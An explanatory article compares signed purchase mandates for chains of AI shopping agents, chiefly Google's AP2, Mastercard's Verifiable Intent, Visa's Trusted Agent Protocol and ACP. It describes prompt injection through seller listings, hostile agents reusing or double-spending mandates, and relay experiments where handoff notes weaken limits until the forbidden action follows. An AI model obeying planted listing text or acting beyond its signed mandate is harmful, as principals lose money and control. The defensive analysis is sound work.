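# Signed machine-readable mandates for purchases made through chains of AI agents

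## How an instruction changes between agents, and what a signature can preserve

A signed mandate is a structured record of what an AI agent may buy or pay for, digitally signed by the principal, the person or organisation for whom the agent buys. Agents built on language models can find a product, agree on a basket and pay for it, often through other agents run by different firms. Each agent reads an instruction and writes a new one for the next, so the firm that releases the money may be acting on words the principal never saw. A mandate gives every party the same fixed text to check the purchase against. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), released in September 2025 and changed substantially in 2026, is one scheme for producing and checking mandates.

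### One purchase, from request to payment

The 2025 version of AP2 includes a sample request to buy two tickets to a certain concert from a certain merchant, for the July show in Las Vegas, on a budget of $1,000, with seats as close to the main stage as possible. Apart from when to buy, the request has five conditions: the number of tickets, the seller, the show, the budget and the position of the seats.

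The principal types or speaks this to a general assistant, which writes a task for a specialist shopping agent based on its reading of the conversation. The shopping agent turns the task into a query for the seller's agent, which may well be in prose, since both agents use language models. The seller's agent replies with a basket of seats, a price and a description. Once the parties agree on a basket, the seller's side passes the order to a payment firm, which requests the means of payment from the principal's wallet (which AP2 calls the credential provider). This sequence of agents and firms is the purchasing chain, and each point where one passes the task to another is a handoff.

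The first three steps mostly use free text. The message to the payment firm is usually structured data with an amount, a currency, a payee and an order number. These fields are exact, but they contain little about what is being bought. A charge of $990 against an order number doesn't include how far the seats are from the stage, so the payment firm can receive a well-formed charge that results from a mistake in an earlier free-text message.

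### Four ways the request can go wrong

An agent can alter a request when handing it to another agent. For example, the principal sets a ceiling of $1,000, but the assistant writes "budget around $1,000", which gives the shopping agent a target instead. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) uses the term "constraint drift" for when a constraint loses its practical force as work passes between agents.

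An error can also enter before anyone signs. Software has to turn the principal's sentence into data fields, and it might enter $1,000 as the limit for each ticket instead of for both. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the 2026 specification, has the shopping agent assemble the mandate once it has worked out what the user wants. The specification does not cover how the agent works that out.

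Some requests are incomplete even when nobody has changed them. In AP2's ticket example, the merchant finds three seating options that all fit, and it can either bring the principal back to choose or sell the cheapest. Agents don't reliably ask in such cases. *ShopSimulator* (2026), a test environment for shopping assistants, puts failure to ask for missing information at 9.40% in its error analysis, the main fault it lists under questioning the shopper. In a similar case from *RealWorldShop* (2026), an agent never clarifies a vague request about a small kitchen.

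Finally, outside text can displace the request. A language model may treat a sentence in a product listing as an instruction, which is known as prompt injection. Sellers can attempt this because their AP2 listings contain free-text fields that they fully control, as *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) describes.

A principal who gets poor seats at the back can't tell from the tickets whether the assistant dropped the condition, the mandate left it out, or text in a listing led the agent to disregard it.

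### What relay experiments have found

The comparison with the children's game of telephone predates most of this work. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small models translate English documents into another language and back 100 times. In one chain through Thai, a story about a lorry driver fined for a fallen load became one about a small car receiving $50,000 in compensation. No purchasing chain does anything quite like this, and the models are now old. Two experiments from the summer of 2026 are closer to the ticket case, and they appear to disagree.

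*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses synthetic office tasks in which an action is forbidden until a condition is met, such as a vendor summary that must not leave the company until security review approves it. One model call read the full file and identified the condition, a second wrote a handoff note, and a third chose an action from the note without access to the underlying policy. In all 1,296 runs, across six model configurations, the first call had identified the condition correctly, so any loss happened afterwards.

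When the note carried the condition across directly, as a record with its own fields, the condition survived every time and no run ended in the forbidden action. When the note left the missing approval for someone later in the chain to resolve, the condition lost its force in 76.7% of runs, and the last agent chose the forbidden action in 60.8%. Repeated compression weakened the condition in 97.2% of runs, though it led to the forbidden action less often (31.9%). The weakened condition sometimes still appeared in the note. In the paper's illustrative example, the note mentions the missing approval but calls it a formality that should not block the deadline. A spending limit can likewise be reduced to something to bear in mind.

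Those percentages measure how harmful each kind of rewriting is when it happens, not how often agents damage instructions in ordinary use. Sun and colleagues chose kinds of rewriting that they suspected were harmful and then induced them. For the compression chains, a single model response simulated all the steps.

In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) gave the agents a different task and got a much milder result. Each brief held twelve facts, such as owners, quantities, deadlines and prohibitions, and passed through six agents in turn. Each agent saw only the previous message and was told to reissue the whole brief. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the relay, at least 97.3% of the facts were still recoverable at the end in each of the five message formats tested. No facts were lost in plain prose when the agents were also told to convey every fact and keep numbers and names verbatim. A model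 with 1.5 billion parameters kept 61% to 82% of the facts, depending on the format.

Zeng attributes the gap between this result and earlier reports of collapse to whether an agent has to copy its input or transform it. That seems right, and it also explains Sun's results, since Zeng's agents copied while Sun's summarised, planned and deferred. A shopping agent is probably closer to Sun's, because its main job is to turn a wish into a search. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) describes chains of eight agents, each of which inherits only a 300-character note from the one before. Relying on the note lost between 19% and 48% of what a model gains from seeing its full history, and using a stronger model did not remove the loss.

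Shortening a message can also lose more of its rules than its facts. In *Facts Without Rules*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) had models summarise conversations that mixed facts with rules on using them, such as "for the scheduler only". Under a 25-word cap, GPT-5-mini's summaries scored 0.997 on preserving facts and 0.69 on preserving rules, on a scale from 0 to 1 where 1 means everything was kept intact. These were privacy rules, so the numbers may not apply to shopping. But a purchase request also mixes facts with rules, and a 25-word note seems much more likely to keep "two tickets, Las Vegas, July" than "only if the total stays under $1,000".

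### How small losses add up

Suppose that each of the five ticket conditions survives each handoff with probability 0.95, independently of the others. Counting the principal's own words to the assistant as the first, there are four handoffs between the principal and the payment firm. That makes twenty chances to lose something, and the probability that all five conditions survive is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

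Any single condition has a much better chance of arriving, 0.95⁴ or about 81%, and on average about four of the five arrive. But a purchase usually has to meet all of the conditions, since tickets for good seats at the right price are useless if they are for the wrong night.

The 0.95 is an assumption, and the answer is sensitive to it. If the losses in Zeng's results are spread evenly over six handoffs, the survival rate per handoff is about 0.995 for the strong model in its worst format and between 0.92 and 0.97 for the weak one. At those rates, all five conditions survive roughly nine times in ten with the strong model, and somewhere between one time in five and one in two with the weak one. The calculation also assumes that conditions are lost independently. If a careless summary tends to drop them together, the chance that all of them survive is higher, and at 0.95 it reaches 81% if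 they are always kept or lost as a set. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) does a similar calculation with the instruction as a single quantity, in which a 3% loss at each step removes 14.1% of the original intent over five agents and 26.3% over ten. This is also a conceptual model with assumed inputs, so it illustrates how losses compound but doesn't measure them.

Agents pass a signed copy along the chain without restating it, so this arithmetic does not apply to it. The seller at the third handoff and the wallet at the end read the same text the principal approved, no matter how many agents have paraphrased the request in between.

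Experiments without signatures suggest that access to the original helps later stages considerably. In *The Decomposition Tax*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) split mathematics problems across several model calls. With four stages, the model Gemma 3 12B solved 15.0% of one problem set when each stage saw only the previous stage's output, and 55.5% when every later stage could also see the original problem. On a second problem set, padding of similar length with the words blanked out recovered none of the lost accuracy, which indicates that the benefit came from the problem's content. When only one stage could see the original again, accuracy was highest if that stage came just after the step that condensed the problem. In a purchase, that stage would be a party downstream of the shopping agent. Similarly, when Sun and colleagues restored the full condition to 64 damaged notes, the share of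 runs with the forbidden action fell from 85.2% to zero.

Supplying the original does not recover all the lost accuracy, since the same Gemma model solved 79.5% of the problems in a single call with no handoffs. In commerce, any agent along the way could also edit an unsigned copy, by accident or on purpose, and the recipient would have no way to know.

### Hashes, keys, signatures and credentials

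A hash function computes a short string, called a digest, from a document of any length. The same document always gives the same digest, but changing "$1,000" to "$1,100" gives a completely different one. With a sound hash function, nobody can feasibly construct a second document that has the same digest as the first. A digest alone is not evidence of who wrote the document, however, because anyone who alters the document can compute a new digest.

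A key pair consists of two mathematically linked values, a private key that its owner keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have. To sign a mandate, the principal's device computes the mandate's digest and feeds it, with the private key, into a signing algorithm, which produces a digital signature that travels with the mandate. A party that checks the mandate before acting on it (a verifier) recomputes the digest from the text it received, then uses the public key to test whether the signature fits. If a single character has changed on the way, the test fails. Agents must therefore forward a mandate exactly as it stands, since even a faithful paraphrase makes the test fail. *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out the procedure for signing and verification.

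A verifiable credential is a set of signed claims in a standard format that software from different firms can read and check. An issuer makes and signs the claims, a holder keeps and presents the credential, and a verifier checks it. For example, a university might issue a degree certificate to a graduate, who shows it to an employer. AP2's mandates are verifiable credentials. In the simplest arrangement, the principal signs the mandate, the shopping agent carries it, and the seller and the credential provider check it.

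NIST's *Digital Signatures* says a signature provides assurance that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody has modified it since. Strictly, the check identifies only the key used to sign, so a thief who has the private key can produce signatures just as valid as the owner's. Security under NIST's standard therefore depends on keeping that key secret.

For the tickets, those two assurances deal well with changes to the instruction at a handoff. Suppose the signed mandate caps the total at $1,000, the agents pass this on as "around $1,000", and the basket comes to $1,080. A verifier that compares the basket with the mandate will refuse it, whatever the agents wrote to each other. This works only if the mandate includes the condition and a verifier checks it.

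A signature check can miss the other distortions. If the mandate wrongly says $1,000 per ticket, a basket at $1,980 satisfies it and the signature is valid. If the mandate doesn't specify seating, any seat satisfies it. And if text planted in a listing steers the agent to worse seats at $990, the purchase is still within the signed limits. Zeng introduced an error similar to the wrongly encoded mandate by replacing a person's name with a wrong one after the third handoff in some of the weak model's chains. The wrong name was still there at the sixth handoff in 83% to 100% of those chains, depending on the format. Wang and colleagues found a similar effect with structured fields. A correct list of who could see a fact cut leaks to 0 in 48 runs, but when the list's permissions were inverted, GPT-5-mini leaked in 44 of 48.

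The data model for verifiable credentials from W3C, the body that standardises web formats, warns that a verifiable credential's claims are not necessarily true. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of AP2, reports purchases that no longer matched the user's intent even though every signed record remained cryptographically valid. According to *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), mandates are strong evidence for the facts signed in them, but they do not show that the signed basket matched the person's request. If a principal approves "$1,000 per ticket" without noticing the words "per ticket", no verifier can detect the mistake.

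## What Google's Agent Payments Protocol signs

A principal who asks for the concert tickets signs different documents under AP2's two versions. Google published version 0.1 in September 2025 and version 0.2, which redesigned the mandates, in April 2026. Papers still mix the two versions. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, from September 2026, describes the 2025 mandates, so a reader of the research needs to know the mandate names from both versions.

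### The 2025 mandates

Version 0.1 had three types of mandate. The Cart Mandate recorded one specific basket, with the items, destination, total, payment method and any refund terms. The seller itself, not its AI agent, signed first, committing to fulfil the order. The principal then approved the basket, typically with a key held in the hardware of their phone or computer.

The Intent Mandate covered purchases made while the principal was away. The shopping agent wrote it and the principal signed it. It could list products, sellers, acceptable payment methods and an expiry time. A field called "prompt playback" held the agent's understanding of the request in natural language, so the principal signed the agent's paraphrase rather than their own words. Showing them the paraphrase was sensible, because it was where they were most likely to spot any misreading by the first agent.

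Too much of the request depended on the paraphrase. In AP2's sample Intent Mandate, the description reads "I'd like some cool red shoes in my size". The fields for sellers and product codes are empty, and the only other conditions are that the shoes be refundable and that the mandate expire at a set time. The sample has no field for a price limit, so the $1,000 ticket budget would have had to go into the description, along with "as close to the main stage as possible". The seller received this mandate and decided whether it could fill the order. A signature keeps the description from changing, but the seller still has to interpret it, and a shop run by agents would often use another language model to do so.

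The Payment Mandate had the narrowest purpose, which was to inform the card network and card issuer that an AI agent had taken part and whether the human was present. In AP2's 2025 flow, the shopping agent created it and the principal's device attested to it. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* describes the wallet as the signer, which doesn't match that flow.

Version 0.1 gave a detailed flow, of 32 steps, only for purchases made while the principal is present. It also described unattended purchases, but its roadmap left support for them to a later version. *Beyond the Mandate* summarises work by Lan and colleagues, who found that an attacker could reuse a version 0.1 mandate, or attach it to a different transaction, without detection.

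### What changed in 2026

Google released version 0.2 in 2026 as it donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body. According to Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*, the main addition was support for purchases with no human present, such as buying limited-run tickets the moment they go on sale.

The protocol now has two types of mandate. The seller checks the Checkout Mandate, which covers what the agent buys. The credential provider, the card network and the payment processor check the Payment Mandate, which covers the payment. Each type has an open form, which sets conditions before anyone knows the exact purchase, and a closed form, which approves one exact purchase.

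| 2025 name | 2026 counterpart | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Intent Mandate | Open Checkout Mandate and open Payment Mandate | Constraints that software can test replace the description in prose |
| Cart Mandate | Closed Checkout Mandate | The seller signs the checkout as a document of its own, and the mandate refers to it by its hash |
| Payment Mandate | Closed Payment Mandate | It now authorises the payment, where before it mainly reported that an agent was involved |
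| Prompt playback field | None | Dropped |

The name "Payment Mandate" is the most likely to mislead, because it stayed the same while the document's function changed. A 2026 paper that uses it could mean either the old document or the new one.

The mandate schemas in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* no longer have a field for prompt playback, the agent's statement of what it thinks the principal wants. The agent must still repeat this back to the principal, and the principal must approve it, but the principal signs a set of constraints on such things as amounts, sellers and items. The refundability field has also been removed, and none of the constraints that AP2 defines replaces it.

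This is a clear improvement for price limits, because a program can compare two numbers without interpreting anything. But under version 0.1, a principal seated at the back of the hall could produce a signed sentence about the main stage, which would at least establish that the agent had understood the wish. Under version 0.2, if the wish never became a constraint, the signed record contains no trace of it. Google could probably have kept both. The mandate format allows new types with extra fields, so a later version could restore the sentence as evidence and still use only the constraints for checking.

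### Five roles, and agents as potential attackers

Version 0.2 defines five roles:

- The shopping agent finds products, builds the basket and makes the purchase.
- The merchant, meaning the seller, provides the checkout and completes it.
- The credential provider releases the means of payment once it has checked the Payment Mandate.
- The merchant payment processor is the payment firm that takes the money on the seller's behalf.
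- The trusted surface is a screen, not run by a language model, that shows the principal the mandate and obtains approval before anyone signs it.

One firm can play several of these roles. A shopping app might contain its own trusted surface and wallet, and a seller might process its own payments. The trusted surface is a new role. Version 0.1 mentioned a trusted device screen in its flow but didn't make it a role with duties.

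Under AP2, the shopping agent is expected to use a language model, the trusted surface must not use one, and the other three roles may or may not. Ordinary web security is enough between two parties that run only conventional software, because an encrypted connection keeps outsiders from altering the messages and the software at each end does what its programmers wrote. It is no longer enough when one party uses a language model, because prompt injection can change what the model does, and the encrypted connection will still deliver the resulting messages unaltered.

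The designers of AP2 assume that nobody can prevent prompt injection, so they treat every language model and every agent as a potential attacker, including the principal's own shopping agent. A mandate therefore has to resist deliberate misuse even by the agent that carries it. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar assumption. It examines only whether the protocol stays secure when an agent takes steps that the rules permit but the user did not intend, regardless of whether an injected instruction or a reasoning error caused them.

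Wherever the AP2 specification calls for validation, the responsible party must therefore use deterministic code, meaning a conventional program that always gives the same output for the same input. A ticket seller may let a chatbot negotiate the basket, but a program must compare that basket with the mandate. Otherwise, text that could cause a model to choose the wrong seats might also cause it to accept a mandate that doesn't cover them. The rule also fits the loss of the prose description, because code can test whether $990 is below $1,000 but not whether two seats are as close to the stage as possible.

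The shopping agent drafts the mandate that the principal signs, even though the agent is presumed to be an attacker. The safeguard at this stage is that the principal reads the draft on the trusted surface. AP2 requires that surface to be free of language models, but this doesn't guarantee that it displays the mandate accurately, and *Beyond the Mandate* lists faithful display as a separate security requirement.

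### A purchase the principal approves on the spot

Suppose the tickets are already on sale and the principal waits while the agent finds two seats for $990 in total. This is AP2's direct mode.

1. The shopping agent and the seller assemble the basket. The seller writes up the final order, called the checkout, and signs it with the seller's key.
2. The shopping agent asks the credential provider which cards are available and picks one.
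3. The shopping agent drafts a closed Checkout Mandate and a closed Payment Mandate, puts the hash of the signed checkout in both, and sends the drafts to the trusted surface.
4. The trusted surface displays them. The principal proves who they are, for example with a fingerprint, and consents. The trusted surface then signs both mandates with the user key and returns them to the agent.
5. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and issues a payment token limited to this purchase.
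6. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the seller. The seller compares the mandate with the current basket and asks the payment processor to charge the card.
7. The payment processor checks that the Payment Mandate inside the token matches this checkout, and takes the payment. It signs a Payment Receipt, and the seller signs a Checkout Receipt.

The agent carries nearly every document in this sequence but signs none of them. The specification acknowledges that an ordinary online checkout could often serve the same purpose, because the principal sees and approves the final order anyway.

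AP2 allows the "user key" in step 4 to belong to either the user or the firm that provides the shopping agent. In the first arrangement, an outside issuer that the verifiers already trust gives the principal's wallet a credential, and the wallet signs with the key attached to it. In the second, the firm signs with its own key after its trusted surface has obtained consent. AP2's sample open mandates follow the second arrangement, with a signing key labelled "agent-provider-key-1". The firm must keep its key where the agent can't reach it, and every verifier has to decide whether to trust the firm, because the signature is only the firm's assertion that the principal agreed.

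### A purchase made in the principal's absence

If the tickets are not yet on sale, the principal may want the agent to buy them when they appear. This is AP2's autonomous mode.

1. The shopping agent drafts an open Checkout Mandate, with the permitted seller, the number of tickets and the acceptable ticket products, and an open Payment Mandate with the $1,000 ceiling. Both name the agent's public key, and the Payment Mandate includes the hash of the Checkout Mandate.
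2. The trusted surface displays both drafts and obtains the principal's consent, then signs them with the user key. The principal leaves.
3. The tickets go on sale. The agent assembles a basket at $990, and the seller signs the checkout with the seller's key, as before.
4. The agent picks out the open mandates that cover this basket. It writes a closed Checkout Mandate and a closed Payment Mandate, and signs both with the agent key. Each closed mandate contains the hash of the checkout and the hash of its open mandate.
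5. The agent sends the open and closed Payment Mandates to the credential provider, which tests the closed one against the conditions in the open one and issues a token.
6. The agent sends the token, with the open and closed Checkout Mandates, to the seller, which tests the goods in the same way. Payment and receipts then follow as in the direct mode.

The principal never sees the $990 basket. The agent's signature identifies which agent acted, but it isn't evidence that the basket is a good one, because AP2 assumes the agent is hostile. The principal therefore has to rely on the conditions for protection. The documentation says these strictly bound the worst case. That seems right for a single payment, since no basket above $1,000 can pass, but how well the conditions limit the choice of seats depends on how narrow the list of acceptable tickets is.

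If a seller or credential provider can't tell whether the basket meets the conditions, it can return an "unresolved constraint" error. The agent may then bring the principal back to approve closed mandates in person, which makes the purchase a direct one. A seller with three suitable blocks of seats could use this error to insist that the principal choose.

AP2 also recommends giving open mandates the shortest lifetime that lets the agent finish the task. In the documentation's sample, they last one hour. The ticket mandate would have to last until the sale opens, which might be weeks away, and an attacker could try to exploit it throughout that time.

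### The SD-JWT format

AP2 writes its mandates as SD-JWTs (Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens). A JSON Web Token is a signed piece of structured data. Its header names the signing method, its payload holds the data, and its signature covers both.

The SD-JWT format adds a way to hide parts of the payload. The signer replaces a value with a digest computed from the value and a random string called a salt, then hands over the value and salt separately in a record called a disclosure. To reveal the value, an agent sends the disclosure with the mandate, and the verifier hashes it and looks for the result in the signed payload. The agent can instead keep the value private by omitting the disclosure. The signature remains valid either way because it covers the digests. The salt prevents a verifier from identifying a hidden seller by hashing likely names until one matches.

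If the principal permits three ticket sellers, the agent can reveal only the one it is buying from, so that seller doesn't learn which rivals were on the list. A hostile agent gains nothing by hiding entries, because the verifier accepts only sellers the agent has revealed, and hiding one reduces the agent's options.

AP2 also protects privacy by dividing the information between the two mandate types. A closed Payment Mandate contains the payee, the amount, the payment method and the checkout's hash, but nothing about the goods. The wallet can confirm that $990 is within the limit but can't check where the seats are. AP2 assigns the job of checking the goods before the sale to the seller, who wants the sale to go through.

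The format also has a feature called key binding, which the autonomous mode depends on. A signed token can name a public key, and whoever presents the token must then add a second piece signed with the matching private key. In AP2 that second piece is the closed mandate. In the documentation's sample, an open Payment Mandate allows up to 20,000 cents at one named shop, and 13 seconds later the agent closes it for a pair of gold trainers at 19,900 cents. The basic SD-JWT format is a published internet specification, RFC 9901, but the method for chaining one mandate to another comes from an individual's 2026 draft, so that part of AP2 is less settled.

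### Which substitution each link prevents

Valid signatures on every document are not enough if an attacker can combine documents from different purchases. Jiang and colleagues looked for such faults in AP2 and three other payment protocols using Tamarin, a tool that either proves a property for every possible sequence of messages in a model or produces a sequence that breaks it. Across 86 cases in the four protocols, they reproduced 46 known or calibration results and found 40 previously undocumented inconsistencies. For each violation they kept, they identified the missing link or check, added it to the model, and proved that the property held in the repaired model.

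AP2's first link is the seller's signature on the checkout, which prevents later changes to the seats or the price.

Both closed mandates then include the hash of the checkout. Suppose a thief copies the Payment Mandate for the tickets and tries to use it for a $990 hotel package from the same seller. The payee and amount match, but the package has a different checkout, so its hash differs and the payment fails. In the Checkout Mandate, the hash stops an agent from getting approval for seats near the stage and then submitting that approval for seats at the back, because the seller must check the hash against its latest checkout. The wallet also receives the hash and could try to work out the basket by hashing likely orders, so AP2 requires a signature method that adds fresh randomness to the signed checkout.

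A principal may have several errands running at once, say $1,000 for tickets and $150 for groceries. The open Payment Mandate for the tickets contains the hash of the open Checkout Mandate for the tickets, so an agent can't use the ticket money to pay for an expensive grocery basket.

If an open mandate didn't name a key, anyone who copied it could use it within its limits, like a signed cheque with the payee and amount left blank. Naming the agent key prevents this, because a thief can't produce a valid closed mandate without the agent's private key.

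The closed mandate contains a hash of the open mandate the agent was acting under, which stops anyone from later pairing it with a looser one. For example, an agent might hold two open mandates from the same principal, one with a $1,000 ceiling and an older one with a $2,000 ceiling. Both name the same agent key, so a verifier needs the hash to tell which one the agent was using. The agent can still choose the looser mandate in the first place if the purchase fits its conditions. The agent-signed mandates in AP2's samples also name their intended recipient and carry a one-time number, which help a verifier reject a copy meant for someone else or one it has already seen.

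All of these links would still allow a hostile agent to sign two closed mandates under the same open mandate and buy two pairs of tickets at $990 each. Each closed mandate would have the right key, the right open mandate and the correct hash of its own checkout. AP2 forbids the agent to present an open mandate again until it has a receipt showing that a verifier rejected the previous attempt, but it relies on the agent, the party it distrusts most, to obey this rule. The documentation suggests putting the agent key behind deterministic code that checks each closed mandate before signing it, which would help if the developer builds it well. Credential providers, card networks and payment processors may also refuse overlapping mandates, though AP2 doesn't require them to.

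*ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem in which each payment is valid by itself but the combination is wrong. A finance agent has four payments to make, of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units. The payer approves one alternative recipient for each and allows at most one change, then decides to redirect the payment of 12. The payments fall due before the settlement service can verify that decision. If an attacker controls the agent and the only limit on changes is a 12-unit cap on redirected money, the attacker can send 12 units to the old recipient and redirect the other three payments, so all 24 units go to the wrong recipients. Limiting the agent to one redirected payment cuts the loss to 16 units, and no control can do better without knowing which plan is current. The researchers tested a MetaMask system, not AP2, and note that because AP2 has a rule against overlapping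 mandates, their model applies only where a deployment leaves such alternatives outstanding.

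## Choosing among the competing schemes

AP2 has several rivals. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026), developed with Google, also records the principal's instructions in signed mandates. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets a seller confirm which agent is visiting its website. The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), which OpenAI and the payment firm Stripe launched in September 2025, gives an agent a payment token with a spending limit.

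| Scheme | Who signs what | Who checks it | What it records |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | The seller signs the checkout. The principal, or the firm behind the agent, signs the conditions or the final purchase. The agent signs the final purchase if the principal is absent. | The seller checks the goods. The credential provider, card network and payment processor check the payment. | The goods and a spending limit |
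| Verifiable Intent | The credential provider signs a credential for the principal's card. The principal's device signs the conditions or the final purchase. The agent signs the final purchase if the principal is absent. | The seller checks the goods. The card network checks the payment. | The goods and a spending limit |
| Trusted Agent Protocol | The agent signs its web request and any customer or payment data it sends. | The seller, or a firm that runs the seller's web infrastructure | The agent's identity, and whether it is browsing or buying |
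| ACP payment token | The principal signs nothing. The agent's platform may sign its request for the token. | The payment firm that issues the token | A spending limit for one seller and one checkout |

### The three layers of Verifiable Intent

Mastercard published Verifiable Intent on 5 March 2026, nearly eight weeks before AP2 v0.2. The draft, version 0.1, covers the credentials' format and the rules for checking them. It leaves out how messages travel between firms, how people get their keys and how firms resolve disputes. Like AP2, it uses the SD-JWT format, and it builds a chain of up to three layers.

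Layer 1 links the principal to a payment card. The credential provider signs it, and it lasts about a year. It contains identity details such as an email address, the last four digits of the card number, and the public key of the principal's device.

Layer 2 contains the principal's instructions, signed by that device. It also includes a hash of Layer 1, as *Quantifying Trust* (2026) explains, so nobody can move the instructions to a different card credential. The rest of Layer 2 depends on whether the principal is there to approve the purchase:

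- In immediate mode, the principal approves the final basket and price. Layer 2 lasts about 15 minutes and the agent only forwards it.
- In autonomous mode, Layer 2 sets conditions and names the agent's public key. It lasts between 24 hours and 30 days. Mastercard's example is a racket and some balls for under $300 from one named tennis shop.

Layer 3 exists only in autonomous mode. Once the agent has chosen a basket, it signs two documents that expire after about five minutes. L3a carries the final payment details to the card network, and L3b carries the final checkout to the seller. Both contain the same hash of the checkout, as in AP2.

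To check an autonomous purchase, the seller verifies the signature on L3b with the agent key named in Layer 2, then the signature on Layer 2 with the device key named in Layer 1, and finally the signature on Layer 1 with the credential provider's public key. The seller needs to trust only the credential provider's key in advance.

For the concert tickets, Layer 2 would name the seller and set the $1,000 ceiling. If the sale were six weeks away, the principal would have to sign again before it opened, because Layer 2 can't last more than 30 days.

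Most of this has a close equivalent in AP2 v0.2. An autonomous Layer 2 corresponds to AP2's open mandates, L3b to the closed Checkout Mandate, and L3a to the closed Payment Mandate. Both schemes can limit the payee, the amount, the total budget and how often the agent may buy. AP2's *Payment Mandate* specification also allows a mandate to restrict which card or account the agent uses.

The schemes differ in who signs for the principal. In Verifiable Intent, the signature always comes from a key on the principal's device, and the credential provider vouches for that key in Layer 1. AP2 also accepts a signature from the firm that provides the shopping agent. The device signature is better evidence of consent, though it doesn't show that the principal understood what was on the screen.

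AP2 is broader because it assigns duties to each party and sets out the order of the steps. Verifiable Intent is closer to a component that AP2 or another protocol could use. Google calls it compatible with AP2. The launch statement from Mastercard's chief digital officer, *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026), describes it as aligned with AP2 but designed to work with any protocol.

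Verifiable Intent records more about the goods than it enforces. Software can test the amount, the payee and the seller, but the specification treats product name, brand, colour and size as background information. Fourez gives buying "a specific item in the right size" as an example of what people might delegate. A verifier could enforce the size only indirectly, through a list of permitted items that are all in that size. A seat's distance from the stage would presumably also be background information, but it might remain in the signed record, which it no longer does under AP2 v0.2.

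Developers can add new types of condition. *Verifiable Intent* (Borthwick and Msebenzi, 2026), a proposed extension, would let a mandate depend on outside facts, such as whether a market is open or a wallet has enough money, with an independent party signing a statement of each fact. A verifier that doesn't recognise a condition must reject the whole mandate. This is the safe choice because ignoring the condition would give the agent more freedom than the principal allowed. But a new condition for seat position would then block purchases from every seller that had not yet updated its software.

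### An identity check and a spending limit

Visa's protocol deals with the older problem of how online shops can tell a customer's agent from a hostile bot. Websites have usually classified automated visitors by their IP address and the software name they report. Cloudflare's *Securing agentic commerce* points out that both are easy to fake.

Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* describes how an approved agent signs each web request. The seller rebuilds the signed text from the request and checks the signature with the agent's public key. VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom* lists three kinds of information the agent sends. The first, "agent intent", indicates that the agent is trusted and has come to browse or buy. The second helps the seller recognise an existing customer, and the third, which is optional, is payment data. The seller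 checks the signatures against Visa's registry of approved agents.

Mastercard and Visa use the word "intent" differently, which can cause confusion. In Mastercard's scheme, it means the principal's instructions, such as a price ceiling. In Visa's, it means the agent's purpose in visiting the website, which is never more specific than "make a purchase."

Visa's protocol gives sellers a reason to trust particular agents, while AP2 is designed on the assumption that any agent may be hostile. According to Legal Context Protocol's *Visa TAP Integration*, a third-party guide, an agent using Visa's protocol signs the customer and payment data with the same private key as the web request. The principal's own key is not used. If an approved agent misunderstands the request, or planted text leads it to buy the wrong seats, all of its signatures will still be valid.

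ACP's token limits the damage an agent can do with a card. Under the Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegate payment* specification, the request for a token contains the card details and an allowance with six fields:

- the type of use, which for now can only be a single payment
- the maximum amount
- the currency
- the seller
- the checkout session
- the expiry time

None of these fields describes the goods. The response contains the token's identifier, its creation time and some metadata, so the agent receives no signed statement of the limits to show anyone else.

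The specification makes a signature on the request optional, but some payment firms require one. Checkout.com's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* documentation calls for an HMAC signature, made with a secret that the agent's platform and the payment firm share. This stops outsiders from forging or altering the request, but it is weaker evidence in a dispute than a signature made with a private key, because either firm could have produced it. Both kinds of signature cover what the platform requested, which may differ from what the principal wanted.

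The checkout session, a record that the seller keeps and the agent can update, contains the details of the goods. The token includes the session's identifier but no hash of its contents. If the session changed from seats near the stage to seats at the back for the same price, the token would not reveal the switch, whereas the checkout hash in an AP2 mandate would. A seller could prevent the switch by locking the session once the token exists, but the protection would depend on the seller's software.

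### Which mistakes each scheme catches

Suppose an assistant's "around $1,000" leads to a $1,080 basket. Under both AP2 and Verifiable Intent, a ceiling signed in advance stops the purchase. Visa's protocol would accept the request because the agent is genuine. With ACP, the result depends on how the platform sets the token's maximum. If ordinary software copies the principal's original figure, the payment fails. If the platform relies on the agent's version of the request, it may ask for a $1,080 token, and the payment goes through. The token still prevents a seller from quoting $990 and then charging $1,080.

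No scheme corrects an error made before anyone signed, such as a $1,000 limit applied to each ticket when it was meant to cover both. If the two tickets then come to $1,980, an ACP token for that amount is as valid as the mistaken mandate.

None of the schemes can add a seating condition that is missing from the mandate. AP2 and Verifiable Intent can restrict the purchase to listed ticket types, but this helps only if someone has made the list.

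The schemes differ most in how they handle planted text in a product listing. If the text sends the agent to an unapproved seller, a signed list of permitted sellers stops the purchase. An ACP token works only at the seller named in it, so an attacker can't use it elsewhere, but a misled agent might name the wrong seller when it requests the token. Visa's protocol doesn't detect the change of seller, because it authenticates the agent and not the agent's reasons. If the text steers the agent to worse seats from the right seller at $990, the purchase can pass under all four schemes.

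Visa's protocol lets the seller turn away an impostor before it reaches the checkout, because a bot pretending to be the principal's shopping agent can't produce the right signature. AP2's agent key also exposes an impostor, but only when the impostor presents a mandate.

When the principal is absent at the time of purchase, only AP2 and Verifiable Intent, of the four schemes, let a seller or wallet check the basket against conditions the principal approved. Of these two, Verifiable Intent seems preferable where the principal's card issuer or wallet supports it, because it is more strongly linked to the principal's device. When the principal is present and reads the final order carefully, an ACP token may be enough, although it leaves no signed record of what they saw.

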